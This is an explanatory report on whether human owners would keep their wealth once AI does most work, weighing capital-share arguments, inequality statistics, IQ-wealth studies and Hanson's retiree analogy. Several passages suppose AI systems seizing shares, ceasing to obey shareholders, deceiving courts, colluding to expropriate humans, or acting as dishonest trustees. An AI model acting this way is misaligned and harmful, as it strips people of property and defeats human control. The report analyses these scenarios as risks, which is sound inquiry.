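# Will human owners keep their wealth once AI does the work? The case for and against expropriation

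## What would it mean for human owners to keep or lose their wealth?

Most people in rich countries live mainly on wages, though many also own a house, a pension or a few shares. If AI systems and robots did nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, wages would shrink to a small part of all income. People would then live mainly on what they own or what others chose to give them. Economists, legal scholars and AI researchers disagree about whether owners would keep their property, partly because they mean different things by keeping it.

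### The scenario

In this report, an "AI workforce" means AI systems and robots of that kind. Capital is everything productive except labour, including machines, chips, buildings, land, the firms that own them, and even a barber's chair and scissors. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the rest is pay for work. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, puts the historical range of the capital share in developed countries at 20% to 40%, though it has recently reached 44% in US business outside farming.

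On the standard account, which Trammell and Patel follow, the capital share has stayed in that range because tools need people to use them. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each new piece earns less and each hour of work earns more. Robots that need no human workers would stay useful as they multiply, and the capital share would climb towards 1. Almost everyone with an income of their own would then be a rentier, a person who lives on income from assets rather than work.

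A capital share near 1 does not by itself mean that wages are zero. Trammell and Patel allow that people might go on working, perhaps for very high pay. If the economy grew a thousandfold and workers received only 1% of it, they would still receive ten times today's national income. Others expect a harsher outcome. *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, quotes Paul Crowley, who asks why anyone would employ him if a machine did everything he does for less than the cost of his food. Obsolescence is the state in which a worker's labour no longer earns more than it costs, which leaves the worker to live on property or charity.

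No such workforce exists yet. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.2% at the time of its latest survey. Forecasts of full automation differ by most of a century. Trammell and Patel cite AI developers who expect it soon, and a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose pooled answers gave it a 25% chance by 2058 and a median date just after 2100.

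A couple with a house, a pension fund and some shares might have $230,000 in home equity and $77,400 in stock, most of it in the pension fund. Those are the 2025 medians for American homeowners and stockholders, as ConsumerAffairs reported in *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. The couple are better off than most, because the median family has a net worth of $215,900, but they could not live off their investments today. At a return of 5%, their stock earns $3,870 a year, while the median family income is $82,200. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% once machines can build more machines. At 100% a year, a rate they use in one illustration, the same stock would earn $77,400, close to what a typical family now lives on. The couple's prospects therefore depend on whether returns rise that far and whether they keep receiving those returns.

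### Who owns what now

The usual measure of how unevenly a population holds something is the Gini coefficient. Take every pair of households, average the gaps between them, and divide by twice the mean:

G = (1 / 2ȳN²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here yᵢ is the holding of household i, ȳ is the mean holding and N is the number of households. The result is 0 when all hold the same and comes close to 1 when one household holds everything. (Among ten households of which one owns it all, G is 0.9.)

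Trammell and Patel base their case on four figures for the United States. The best check on these figures is the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve runs every three years. The survey oversamples rich households because a small number of them hold so much of total wealth.

| Figure for the United States | Trammell and Patel | Survey, 2022 | Survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, wealth | 0.75 | 0.83 | wealth inequality little changed |
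| Gini coefficient, income before redistribution | 0.42 | 0.61 (before tax, government transfers included) | income inequality slightly lower |
| Households with no net wealth | about 25% | 7% to 8% | under 10% |
| Households with no stock | 42% | 42% | 44% |

Trammell and Patel first gave the Gini coefficient for wealth as 0.83, citing a report by the bank UBS. When that report went offline, Trammell supposed the number was a mistake and replaced it with 0.75. But Kuhn and Ríos-Rull (2025), in *Income and Wealth Inequality in the United States*, also computed 0.83 from the 2022 survey. They found that the coefficient rose from 0.79 in 1989 to 0.86 in 2016, then fell as rising house prices increased middle-class wealth. The Federal Reserve's summary for 2025 calls wealth inequality "little changed", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own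 Tables Disagree* (2026), so 0.83 remains the better figure. At the 2025 mean net worth of $1.24 million, a coefficient of 0.83 implies that the wealth of two randomly chosen households differs by about $2.1 million on average.

Kuhn and Ríos-Rull found an income Gini of 0.61, and their measure already counts government transfers, so 0.42 looks much too low for income "before redistribution". Trammell and Patel reason that if every household held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to match the wealth Gini as the capital share approached 1. With the survey's figures, automation would raise the income Gini from 0.61 to 0.83. That endpoint is higher, but the increase is 0.22 instead of 0.33.

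Trammell and Patel's figure of about 25% is too high for the share of Americans with zero or negative net worth. Kennickell (2024), who led the survey for many years, found in the 2022 data that net worth was negative at the 7th percentile, $1 at the 8th and $27,000 at the 25th. *A Country of Mini-Millionaires?* (Dollars & Sense, 2024) reports that 7.5% of households owe more than they own, and *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America* (Urban Institute, 2026) reports a net worth of $210 at the 10th percentile in 2025. The claim is not far off, though, as a description of who could live off capital. The median net worth of the poorest quarter fell from $3,800 in 2022 to $1,700 in 2025 (Money Talks News, *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*), and nobody can live on the return from that.

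The figure for stock is right for 2022, and the share of families holding none had risen slightly by 2025, to 44%. Only 19% of families held shares in their own name in 2025 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*), and the other stockholding families owned them only through funds and retirement accounts. The amounts held are even more unequal. By Trammell and Patel's count for 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.9. Total wealth is a little less concentrated, with 73% held by the top tenth of households and 2% by the bottom half, according to People's Policy Project's *wealth distribution in 2022* (2023).

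These surveys exclude the 400 richest Americans on the *Forbes* list, so they understate wealth at the top. As Kennickell notes, they count retirement accounts that a household controls but not traditional pensions, which give a retired worker a right to payments but not to the fund behind them. They also leave out Social Security. Many households with little measured wealth have been promised payments by an employer or a government, and the value of those promises depends on the employer's or government's willingness to keep them.

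### Five ways to lose

Expropriation is the taking of property, by force or by law, without the owner's consent or full compensation. Only some of the ways the couple could end up poorer involve expropriation.

AI systems might seize what the couple own. If AIs run the company, the bank and the share register, they could move the shares to their own accounts or stop obeying the shareholders. Zvi thinks a more orderly version is plausible, in which AIs that already own property agree to take what humans have while still respecting one another's property rights. That would be selective expropriation, where one group loses its property while everyone else's stays secure.

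Other humans might take the owners' wealth. A ruling group with a robot army could do so without anyone else's consent. A democracy might tax capital heavily, as Trammell and Patel recommend, and Zvi regards such a tax as the benign case of not respecting private property. Who loses depends on the tax. A steeply progressive one would fall on the largest fortunes, and a couple with $307,400 might well receive more than they paid. Wealth would then pass from some human owners to other humans, with no loss to humans as a group.

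Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone taking it, if nobody enforces their claims. A share is an entry in a register that a court will make the company honour. If the company stops paying dividends and no court or police force will act, the couple have only their certificate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, compares faith in human property titles to waving an index card that claims ownership of the sea. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a friendlier version, in which well-meaning superintelligences level out human inequalities, so that old titles lose their meaning and nobody goes short. He is not optimistic about it, because AI companies have every reason to build systems that follow the company's orders.

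The couple could also lose wealth relative to other owners through legal, voluntary transactions. Their pension fund may grow at 5% a year while other capital doubles. It may buy the wrong assets from sellers who know far more than its managers. Or, because they have no wages, the couple may spend their whole return each year while richer owners reinvest most of theirs.

Finally, richer buyers may outbid the couple for things that nobody can make more of. Trammell and Patel expect little of this for ordinary houses. They imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach and ignoring the single-family homes around Kansas City. Land in bulk is also cheap today. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of the median US house buys more than 400 acres. But they expect land to become far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world.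 Because food and shelter require land and energy, a household whose account had grown tenfold could then buy less with it than before.

### Wealth share and absolute wealth

A group's wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that it owns. Its absolute wealth is what its holdings can buy, regardless of what others own. Suppose that, in real terms, the couple's $307,400 grows tenfold while the world's wealth grows a thousandfold. They can buy ten times as much as before, but their share has fallen by 99%. Writers may call this a loss or a large gain, depending on which measure they use.

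Outright seizure lowers both the couple's share of wealth and what their money buys, and so does a collapse of enforcement. Unused opportunities and slow growth in their wealth lower only the share, at least at first. Higher prices for scarce goods can reduce what their money buys even in a year when their share holds steady. An argument that humans will lose nearly all of their share of wealth is therefore not evidence that they will be poor, nor does a forecast of enormous riches for everyone show that humans will still own much of the economy.

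Zvi and Patel disagree about how much a falling share of wealth matters. Zvi says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth, and no ageing or death, in a world where other people own galaxies. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone else lives on the equivalent of $10 million a year. Zvi's view depends on politics staying stable enough for him to enjoy his gain in peace, and he takes seriously the investor Paul Graham's worry that the very rich turn money into political power. If owners with a vast share can rewrite the law or outbid everyone for land, a household with a tiny share has reason to fear for its absolute wealth too. The distinction between share and absolute wealth therefore holds best for goods that machines can make without limit, under laws that nobody is powerful enough to change.

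It also matters whose shares are being compared. Trammell and Patel ask how capital will be divided among people, and conclude that approximately all of it will go to the richest and most patient. Their critics mostly ask how it will be divided between people and AIs. If a few thousand families owned everything, the division among people would be a disaster, but human owners would have kept their wealth in the critics' sense.

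### The dispute since 2009

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people could keep their property among far abler machines, much as retirees keep theirs among younger workers, provided that humans and machines lived under the same law. Fifteen years later, "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", published on the blog No Set Gauge, assumed that property would survive and warned that, with no labour left to sell, nobody could rise and the ranking of fortunes on the day of automation would last for ever. A reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten said that governments might tax the fortunes away, or that property itself might lose its meaning. Trammell and Patel then made an economic argument for the worry, and responses came within days. Zvi said they had tacitly assumed that humans would remain the main holders of capital and still make sound decisions among minds that outmatched theirs, and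 that property claims would hold at any scale, up to galaxies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that property has not been robust against changes of this size in the past. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit called trust in human property a second stage of denial, after trust in human labour. Guive Assadi had proposed giving AIs property rights of their own so that they would have a stake in the legal system, but Zvi answered that the AIs would then end up with all the capital even if they never took any human's property. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubted that machines of such ability would still answer to human owners under the property law of 2025.

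## Does superior intelligence bring control of wealth?

Many of these objections assume that AIs far more intelligent than people would come to control most wealth. Evidence about people gives some reason to doubt this. People who score well on intelligence tests earn moderately more than others, but the scores are a poor predictor of wealth, and nobody expects the most intelligent 1% of citizens to end up with everyone else's property. By the same reasoning, human owners could keep their wealth even if their AI workforce were much more intelligent than they are. The strength of this argument depends on how weak the link between intelligence and wealth is among people, and on whether AIs would share the human limits that keep it weak.

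### Test scores, income and wealth

Researchers usually describe such a link by its correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means the two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 means they rise together along an exact straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that can be accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the other.

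The most frequently cited study, economist Jay Zagorsky's *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), used a US government survey that has followed the same group of Americans since they were young in 1979. It compared the 2004 finances of 7,403 of them, who were by then in their forties, with their scores on an aptitude test that the armed forces give to recruits. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure drawn from Zagorsky's data, shows a correlation of about 0.30 between scores and income, which means that test scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in income. With other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Someone with an IQ of 130, in the top 2%, would therefore earn about $7,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone with an IQ of 100.

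Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth once he controlled for other differences between people. He concluded that intelligence "is not a factor for explaining wealth". Ohio State University's press release for the study, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), reports that 6% of people with IQ scores above 125 had a credit card at its limit and 11% sometimes missed payments. The share with a card at its limit rose from 7.7% among the lowest scorers to 12.1% at an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4% at 115 and then rose again. Zagorsky suspected that high scorers save less of what they earn, but his data could not show whether they do.

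Zagorsky's uncontrolled figures fit that conclusion less well. The blog Fat Knowledge (2007) quotes a *New Scientist* report that put median net worth at almost $128,000 for people with an IQ of 120 and $58,000 for those with an IQ of 100. In a 2009 mailing-list post, the psychologist James Clark put the raw correlation between IQ and wealth in Zagorsky's paper at about 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in wealth.

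A doubling of the median and a correlation of 0.16 can both be right, because people with the same score differ so much in wealth. One may have started a firm while another has divorced twice, and people inherit money whatever their scores. Averaging removes most of this individual luck. Clark found that average net worth rose with IQ almost in a straight line, with one reversal. (Scientific American mentions what is probably the same reversal, in which people with an IQ of about 105 had more on average than people at 110.) Such averages cannot predict how rich any one person will be, but they matter more in the dispute about AI because it concerns two groups.

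Some of Zagorsky's controls also excluded ways that intelligence could build wealth. He held constant years of schooling, type of work, divorce and inheritance, but test scores and schooling had a correlation of 0.62 in his data. If a bright student stays in education longer, gets a better job and saves part of the salary, comparing people with equal schooling and similar jobs leaves out most of what the student gained by being bright. Clark made this objection, and it is a good one, though it applies less to inheritance, which a researcher has good reason to hold constant.

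It is unclear how much of the gap is due to schooling. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports from the same study that an extra year of education went with just over $2,200 more net worth. At that rate, four more years would add about $9,000, far less than the $70,000 difference between the two medians. But this estimate, too, probably comes from comparing people in similar jobs, in which case it leaves out the wealth people gain when education leads to better jobs.

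Family background could explain the raw link if rich parents produce both high scores and rich children. Marks (2022) tested this in the same American cohort and a later one, using school grades, education, occupation, income and wealth as outcomes. The estimated effects of cognitive ability fell only slightly when he controlled for family background, including the parents' income and wealth, whereas the effects of background fell a good deal when he controlled for ability. Zagorsky's correlation with income may be too low, because income in a single year is a noisy measure. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?* used the same cohort's median family income over 26 rounds of the survey and found a correlation of 0.46.

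So among Americans, intelligence probably raises wealth, mostly through education and work. Wealth also depends a great deal on chance and circumstance.

### Ability and investing

Income from work would matter little in an economy where machines do the work, so evidence on how people handle their capital is more relevant. Finland has unusually good records. Nearly every Finnish man takes a test of mathematical, verbal and logical ability when he begins military service at about 19 or 20, and the army sorts the results into nine bands. For *IQ and Stock Market Participation*, Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009) matched the scores of 158,044 men around Helsinki with their tax returns and with the national register of shareholdings for 2000.

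| Finnish men, 2000 | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|
| Average income from work | €16,062 | €31,707 |
| Average taxable net worth | €3,627 | €43,619 |
| Share who own stock | 8% | 41% |

Income roughly doubled from the lowest band to the highest, while net worth rose twelvefold, so wealth can vary with ability more steeply than income does. The men were all under 50 and the sums are small, so the table is little evidence about great fortunes. One likely reason for the steeper rise in wealth is that high scorers were far more likely to own shares, which earn more than bank deposits over long periods. This was true even among the most affluent tenth of the men, for whom the cost of opening an account would hardly have mattered. Differences in brothers' scores also helped to predict which of them owned stock, so family background cannot be the whole explanation.

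Grinblatt and his co-authors treated controls differently from Zagorsky. In the second-highest intelligence band, 36.6% of men owned stock, compared with 10.5% in the second-lowest. About three fifths of that gap was associated with differences in wealth, education, income and similar factors. They regarded these factors as channels through which intelligence affects stock ownership, so they added them to its direct effect.

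High scorers also chose better shares. In a companion paper, *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (2009), the same economists followed trades over about eight years. Shares that the highest scorers had bought one or two days earlier beat the recent purchases of below-average scorers by about 11% a year, after adjustment for risk and for the investors' wealth, age and trading habits. High scorers also got slightly better prices when they traded. The published version, *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (2012), added that high scorers were less prone to sell winning shares and hold on to losing ones, and made more use of losses to cut their tax.

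This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because it faded to almost nothing within a month. Even at full strength for the whole month, it would have been worth about 0.9% of each purchase, or €90 on €10,000, and the typical investor in the sample traded only five times over the whole period. Poor results may matter more for low scorers. CFA Institute's *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2012), a summary of the published research, suggests that they may stay out of the market partly because they earn worse returns for the risk they take.

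An AI system could constantly look for small gains in every market, so an edge that barely helps a Finnish conscript might be worth a great deal to it. But competition from other AI systems would shrink those gains. Researchers have begun to study the simplest version of this competition by having stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones.

The evidence on lifetime wealth comes from *Genetic Endowments and Wealth Inequality* (Barth, Papageorge and Thom, 2019), a study of 2,590 retired American households of European ancestry. It used a polygenic score instead of an intelligence test. The score adds up the tiny associations between over a million genetic variants and years of schooling. The researchers measured differences in the score in standard deviations, a unit of spread (on an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points). The wealth gap between households with higher and lower scores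 shrank as they controlled for more factors.

| Held constant | Extra wealth per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% |
| Age, family structure and ancestry | 21.8% |
| These and lifetime earnings | 17.9% |
| These (without earnings) and years of schooling | 8.5% |
| These, with detailed education and lifetime earnings | 4.7% |

Education thus accounts for most of the gap, as Clark's objection to Zagorsky suggests, but not all of it. The highest-scoring quarter of households had over $475,000 more wealth than the lowest-scoring quarter, but had earned only about $380,000 more over their working lives. Barth and his co-authors found signs that the remainder comes from financial decisions. High-scoring households were more likely to own stock, planned further ahead, estimated the odds of economic events more accurately, and less often treated an event as certain or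 impossible.

The most telling comparison was between retirees with a traditional pension, which left them no investment choices to make, and retirees without one. The link between score and wealth was more than four times as strong among those without. People who are bad at handling money evidently lose much less when someone else handles it. Human owners in an automated economy might protect themselves in the same way by having an AI system manage their savings, provided it served them loyally.

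The polygenic score is not a measure of intelligence, and Barth and his co-authors avoid calling it "ability". It may reflect personality as well as cognition, and since parents who pass on genes usually also raise their children, some of the effect may come from upbringing. The link with wealth also flattened, and reversed slightly, among households more than one standard deviation above the average. If extra ability stops adding to wealth beyond some point, that would matter a good deal for any forecast about AI.

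### Do the ablest people come out on top?

Swedish data seem to show a similar flattening. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on the Swedish conscription test. Ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The sociologists believe family resources or luck explain extreme success better than ability does (Fortune, 2023). Their research was limited to men in one country and to cognitive skills (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

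Very similar data from Finland show no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared the test scores of several hundred thousand Finnish men with their later earnings and found that the link grew steeper towards the top. The top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile on the test, while men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged the 68th. Terviö calls his note very preliminary and cannot explain why the two countries differ.

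Both studies mostly measure how clever high earners are rather than how much the cleverest people earn. Even without any plateau, with a correlation of 0.30 and bell-shaped distributions, the top 1% of earners would average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ability, because many moderately able people compete for the top places and luck decides which of them succeed. A modest average among top earners therefore does not prove that high ability is useless. The studies also cover only pay, and Swedish wage records do not show who owns Swedish companies.

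### From people to machines

All of these studies cover people, whose abilities span a narrow range next to the gap that the critics have in mind. A weak correlation within a narrow range reveals little about differences far outside it, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a person's position on a scale of wealth depends on ability and on everything else, which we can call luck:

W = 0.16 · A + L

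Here A is ability, in standard deviations above the human average, and L is luck. W also has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between ability and wealth is 0.16, the same as Zagorsky's raw figure. The table shows how often a person of higher ability would be richer than someone of average ability, both if wealth keeps rising with ability at the same rate without limit and if it stops rising once ability reaches two standard deviations above the average.

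| Ability of the other party | Chance of being richer if wealth keeps rising | Chance if the rise stops at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 55% | 55% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 59% | 59% |
| 20 standard deviations above average | 99% | 59% |

On either assumption, ability predicts which of two people is richer only slightly better than a coin toss. A gap of 20 standard deviations would predict it almost perfectly on the first assumption and hardly at all on the second. Only about one person in 44 scores more than two standard deviations above the average, so a survey of a few thousand people could hardly distinguish between the assumptions. The correlation also depends on who is in the sample. If half the population were ordinary people and half were machines 20 standard deviations abler, the correlation would rise from 0.16 to 0.85 on the first assumption,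 even though each unit of ability added as much wealth as before.

So Zagorsky's result doesn't show that human owners are safe, and the model doesn't show that they will lose. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, though the flattening in the Swedish and American data gives the second some support. The number 20 is also only an illustration, because IQ tests measure people relative to other people and don't define what it would mean to be 20 standard deviations above them all.

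People also live under the same law, whatever their ability. A brilliant Finn could buy his neighbour's shares, but the police and the courts would stop him from altering the share register to make them his own. The studies therefore measure how much ability helps people to earn, save and invest when theft is difficult. This evidence would also apply to AI systems if the law bound them equally well, but not to a much abler party that could deceive a court, take over a share register or make itself indispensable to the police.

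A person, however intelligent, can hold only one or two jobs at a time. Zagorsky estimates that someone 30 IQ points above the average earns up to $18,500 a year more. If a company ran a million copies of an AI system, and each earned that much more than an average worker, the extra income would be $18.5 billion a year. The copies would compete with one another and push down the price of their work, but human careers are still a poor guide to how much a single superior mind could earn.

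A clever person grows rich from high wages because those wages belong to the person who earns them, but what an AI system earns today belongs to the company that runs it or the customer who uses it. However able the system became, under present law its work would directly enrich the people who own the capital. Intelligence could move wealth from humans to AIs only if the law let AIs own property, if AIs took it, or if human owners kept legal title to their property but lost any real say over it.

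AIs that did own property might build it up faster than clever people do. The high scorers in Zagorsky's study seem to have spent much of their extra income. An AI with no family, old age or personal spending to pay for could reinvest almost all of its income, if its goals gave it a reason to. Those goals would depend on how people design and train it, and can't be inferred from ability tests.

### Nations and species

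Cognitive skills seem to matter more for the incomes of countries than for those of individuals. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann's *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012) compared international test results in mathematics and science with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Where students scored one standard deviation higher, income per person grew about two percentage points a year faster, after adjusting for starting income and years of schooling. Over 40 years, that extra growth would make a country's income more than twice what it would otherwise be. Within the United States, by Zagorsky's figures, a difference of one standard deviation between individuals is associated with only $3,500 to $9,200 more income a year.

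A likely reason is that skilled people raise one another's output. An engineer earns more in a country with good suppliers, competent officials and other engineers to learn from, but comparing neighbours doesn't show this benefit because they all share it. Copies of an AI system that worked together might gain in the same way, and by far more than their individual test scores would suggest. But good government may produce both good schools and fast growth, and with only 50 countries in the national evidence, it is difficult to separate the effect of schooling from that of government.

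Growth also differs from ownership, and Zagorsky points out that national income is not wealth. When a country grows faster than its neighbours, the neighbours' citizens do not usually lose their farms as a result. If AIs and humans were like two such countries, humans would own a smaller share of total wealth, but perhaps more wealth in absolute terms.

Those who fear a worse outcome compare species instead. Chimpanzees know their relatives, trade favours and fight rival bands for territory, but none of this gave them a place in the human economy. People took the land they wanted, and chimpanzees now live in what remains of their forests or in zoos, partly dependent on human charity. *Homo erectus* made stone tools and may have divided up work, but it still went extinct. On this view, when a species falls far enough behind, its successor builds its own economy and ignores any earlier arrangements,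 so the older species cannot trade even on bad terms.

The comparison covers a wider gap in intelligence than exists among humans, and it shows that a large enough gap can leave the weaker side with almost nothing. Its details are less certain. The last known *Homo erectus* fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old and probably predate the arrival of modern humans there, so competition with us may have had nothing to do with the extinction. Humans differ from chimpanzees in language and in the knowledge they pass between generations, as well as in individual intelligence. An AI workforce trained on human writing would start with both the language and the accumulated knowledge.

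The greatest difference is legal. No chimpanzee ever held a property title that humans had agreed to respect, or could hire a human lawyer to defend one. Human owners already have courts, contracts and share registers, and AI systems may come to rely on the same ones. Owners could also employ AIs as trustees with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Supporters of this idea argue that apes would have done well enough if they could have entrusted their forests to honest human managers and invested in the stock market. But an owner who no longer understood the economy would struggle to tell an honest manager from a dishonest one.

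## Why do retirees and heirs keep what they own, and would humans be in their position?

Retirees live among people who do nearly all the work, are mostly stronger and quicker than they are, and could easily overpower them. Yet older people own a large share of the wealth in every rich country, and most of them keep it until they die. Some heirs who have never worked also keep their fortunes. If humans in an automated economy would be in the same position, having no labor to sell would not by itself endanger their property.

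### A country to retire in

Hanson drew this comparison in a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what sort of future robots they wanted, and most chose weak, stupid, short-lived ones that people could easily kill. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts would accept very capable robots but thought it vital that the robots have the right values. Hanson believed both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

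He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere with good products at low prices, demand for their skills, people they liked and little fear of theft. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of sickly people, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about demand for their skills, but would still want the other advantages.

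Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones to live with are able and law-abiding, because they make good trading partners. Later, when humans have few skills to offer, it matters most that robots respect human property. He argued that this depends on a single body of law governing disputes among robots as well as disputes between robots and humans. A robot then has to buy what it wants, and humans need not care much what that is. He expected the world to be so rich that humans' "retirement income" would pay for a comfortable, though not central, place in it.

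One reader replied that a single AI with all the power would have no equals to keep the peace with, so the law would also have to stop power from concentrating. The comparison is also weak because a retiree whose adopted country turns against foreigners can call her embassy or go home, while humans would have no other country to go to.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies the idea to brain emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to think and work as the original people would. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he expects trillions of ems, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, to run about a thousand times faster than humans and double the economy every month or less. Humans would live away from the hot, crowded em cities and support themselves with the returns on their investments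 there.

In the book's main passage on human property, Hanson gives two reasons why people today don't kill retirees and take their belongings (quoted in Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib, 2016). Doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems on which everyone relies, and working people have close ties to many retirees. Hanson admits that workers expect to become old, whereas ems would not expect to become human. But ems would retire too, and retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave humans their property.

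In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson had also suggested improving the odds by enforcing retirement and bequest contracts strictly and consistently. If that practice became deeply entrenched, later generations would hesitate to break such contracts for fear that the rest of contract law would unravel. Chalmers's ideal was a proof that AI systems, and every system they went on to build, would have benign values. Hanson thought his own approach was far easier and had succeeded many times in history.

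None of this helps people who have nothing to retire on. Hanson warns that humans without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

### What older households and heirs own

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains how the central bank estimates who holds American wealth. The bank divides up the household total from the national balance sheet using the Survey of Consumer Finances, with projections for the quarters since the last survey. The website Wealth in America, which republishes the results, gives these totals by age for the third quarter of 2025.

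| Age of head of household | Wealth (trillions) | Share of all household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | $11.38 | 7% |
| 40 to 54 | $34.16 | 20% |
| 55 to 69 | $72.04 | 42% |
| 70 and over | $55.33 | 32% |

Americans over 70 held only 19% in 1989, as Fortune (2025) reports from the same accounts. Part of the increase is because more Americans are old. The economist Edward Wolff accounted for this by comparing the average older household with the average of all households. NBER's *Shifting Wealth of US Age Groups* (2025), a summary of his study, reports that households headed by someone aged 75 or over were 5% richer than average in 1983 and 55% richer in 2022. They gained from rising house and share prices, and they owed less on their mortgages. Households under 35 fell from 21% of the average to 16%. The typical older household is also doing well. Compound Ladder's *Average Net Worth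 by Age in America (2026 Data)* (2026) reports that median net worth in the 2025 survey was highest for those aged 75 and over.

*Economic Heterogeneity Indicators* (Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that wealth per household had grown especially fast among people under 40 since the pandemic. Many people between 55 and 69 also still work. Even so, the figures for people over 70 are hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose their property once they stop being productive.

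Heirs are a better test than retirees of whether an owner needs to have been useful, because retirees earned much of what they own. Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2017), in *On the Share of Inheritance in Aggregate Wealth*, estimated how much of all private wealth was inherited rather than built up by its owners. In Europe the share was 70% to 80% before the First World War, fell to 30% to 40% between 1950 and 1980, and had recovered to 50% to 60% by 2010. The American share seems to have followed the same pattern with smaller swings, though the data for recent decades are poor.

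Heirs' wealth seems to depend more on the parents who raise them than on ability inherited from their biological parents. This matters for human owners because they would be far less able than the AI systems around them and could not rely on ability to stay rich. *Poor Little Rich Kids?* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2020) compared the wealth of Swedish adoptees with that of their biological parents, who gave them their genes, and their adoptive parents, who gave them their upbringing and inheritance. The adoptive parents' wealth predicted the child's wealth much better than the biological parents' did, even before the child had inherited anything, and inheritances widened the difference.

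Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, studied Korean-born children whom an agency had placed with Norwegian families effectively at random, so wealthier couples were no more likely to adopt children with better prospects. For each extra $10,000 that the adoptive parents owned, the child had on average about $2,250 more wealth as an adult.

People with no special talent for managing money therefore inherit it and keep a good part of it. But the adoptees may have learned to manage it from the parents who raised them, and their rivals were other Scandinavians of roughly equal ability. No heir in either study had to protect a fortune from people who could outthink every lawyer and accountant the family could hire.

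### What protects these owners

A retiree can go to court on the same terms as a worker. If her broker refuses to hand over her shares, a judge will order him to. Human owners would have this protection among AIs only if Hanson's condition held and both sides used the same courts. Caplan (2016) doubts that they would. He argues that most people would not regard ems as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either, and a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. An enslaved em could not sue, and because it would own nothing, it would lose nothing of its own if the courts stopped enforcing property claims. It would therefore have little reason to protect the courts on which human shareholders relied. Human legislators will write the first rules, so whether AIs share the law with humans is partly up to them.

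Retirees are also protected by their votes. The Census Bureau found that about 75% of US citizens aged 65 and over voted in the 2024 presidential election, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24. Any party that proposed to confiscate retirement accounts would face the most reliable voters in the country. Humans would keep this protection as long as AIs could not vote. Hanson expects that democracies in the em world would probably weight votes by speed, so that an em running a thousand times faster than a human would get a thousand times the vote. With a trillion such ems and eight billion humans, humans would have about one vote in 125,000. One of Hanson's readers imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the air, because it rusts metal and feeds fires, and asked on what basis ten billion humans could object. Hanson had noted in 2009 that the citizens of a democracy might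 worry about large numbers of newcomers voting to overturn the law.

Family ties protect owners because most people would not rob their own parents and expect to inherit from them anyway. An AI would not inherit from a human unless someone named it in a will. Ems would start with real family ties, because an em copied from a woman with living parents would remember growing up with them, but these ties might not last long. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan predicts that within a few of their own generations ems would have a separate identity and their own social circles. AI systems that are not copies of anyone have no relatives. Their designers could train them to care about people, but Hanson meant his case to work without agreement on values.

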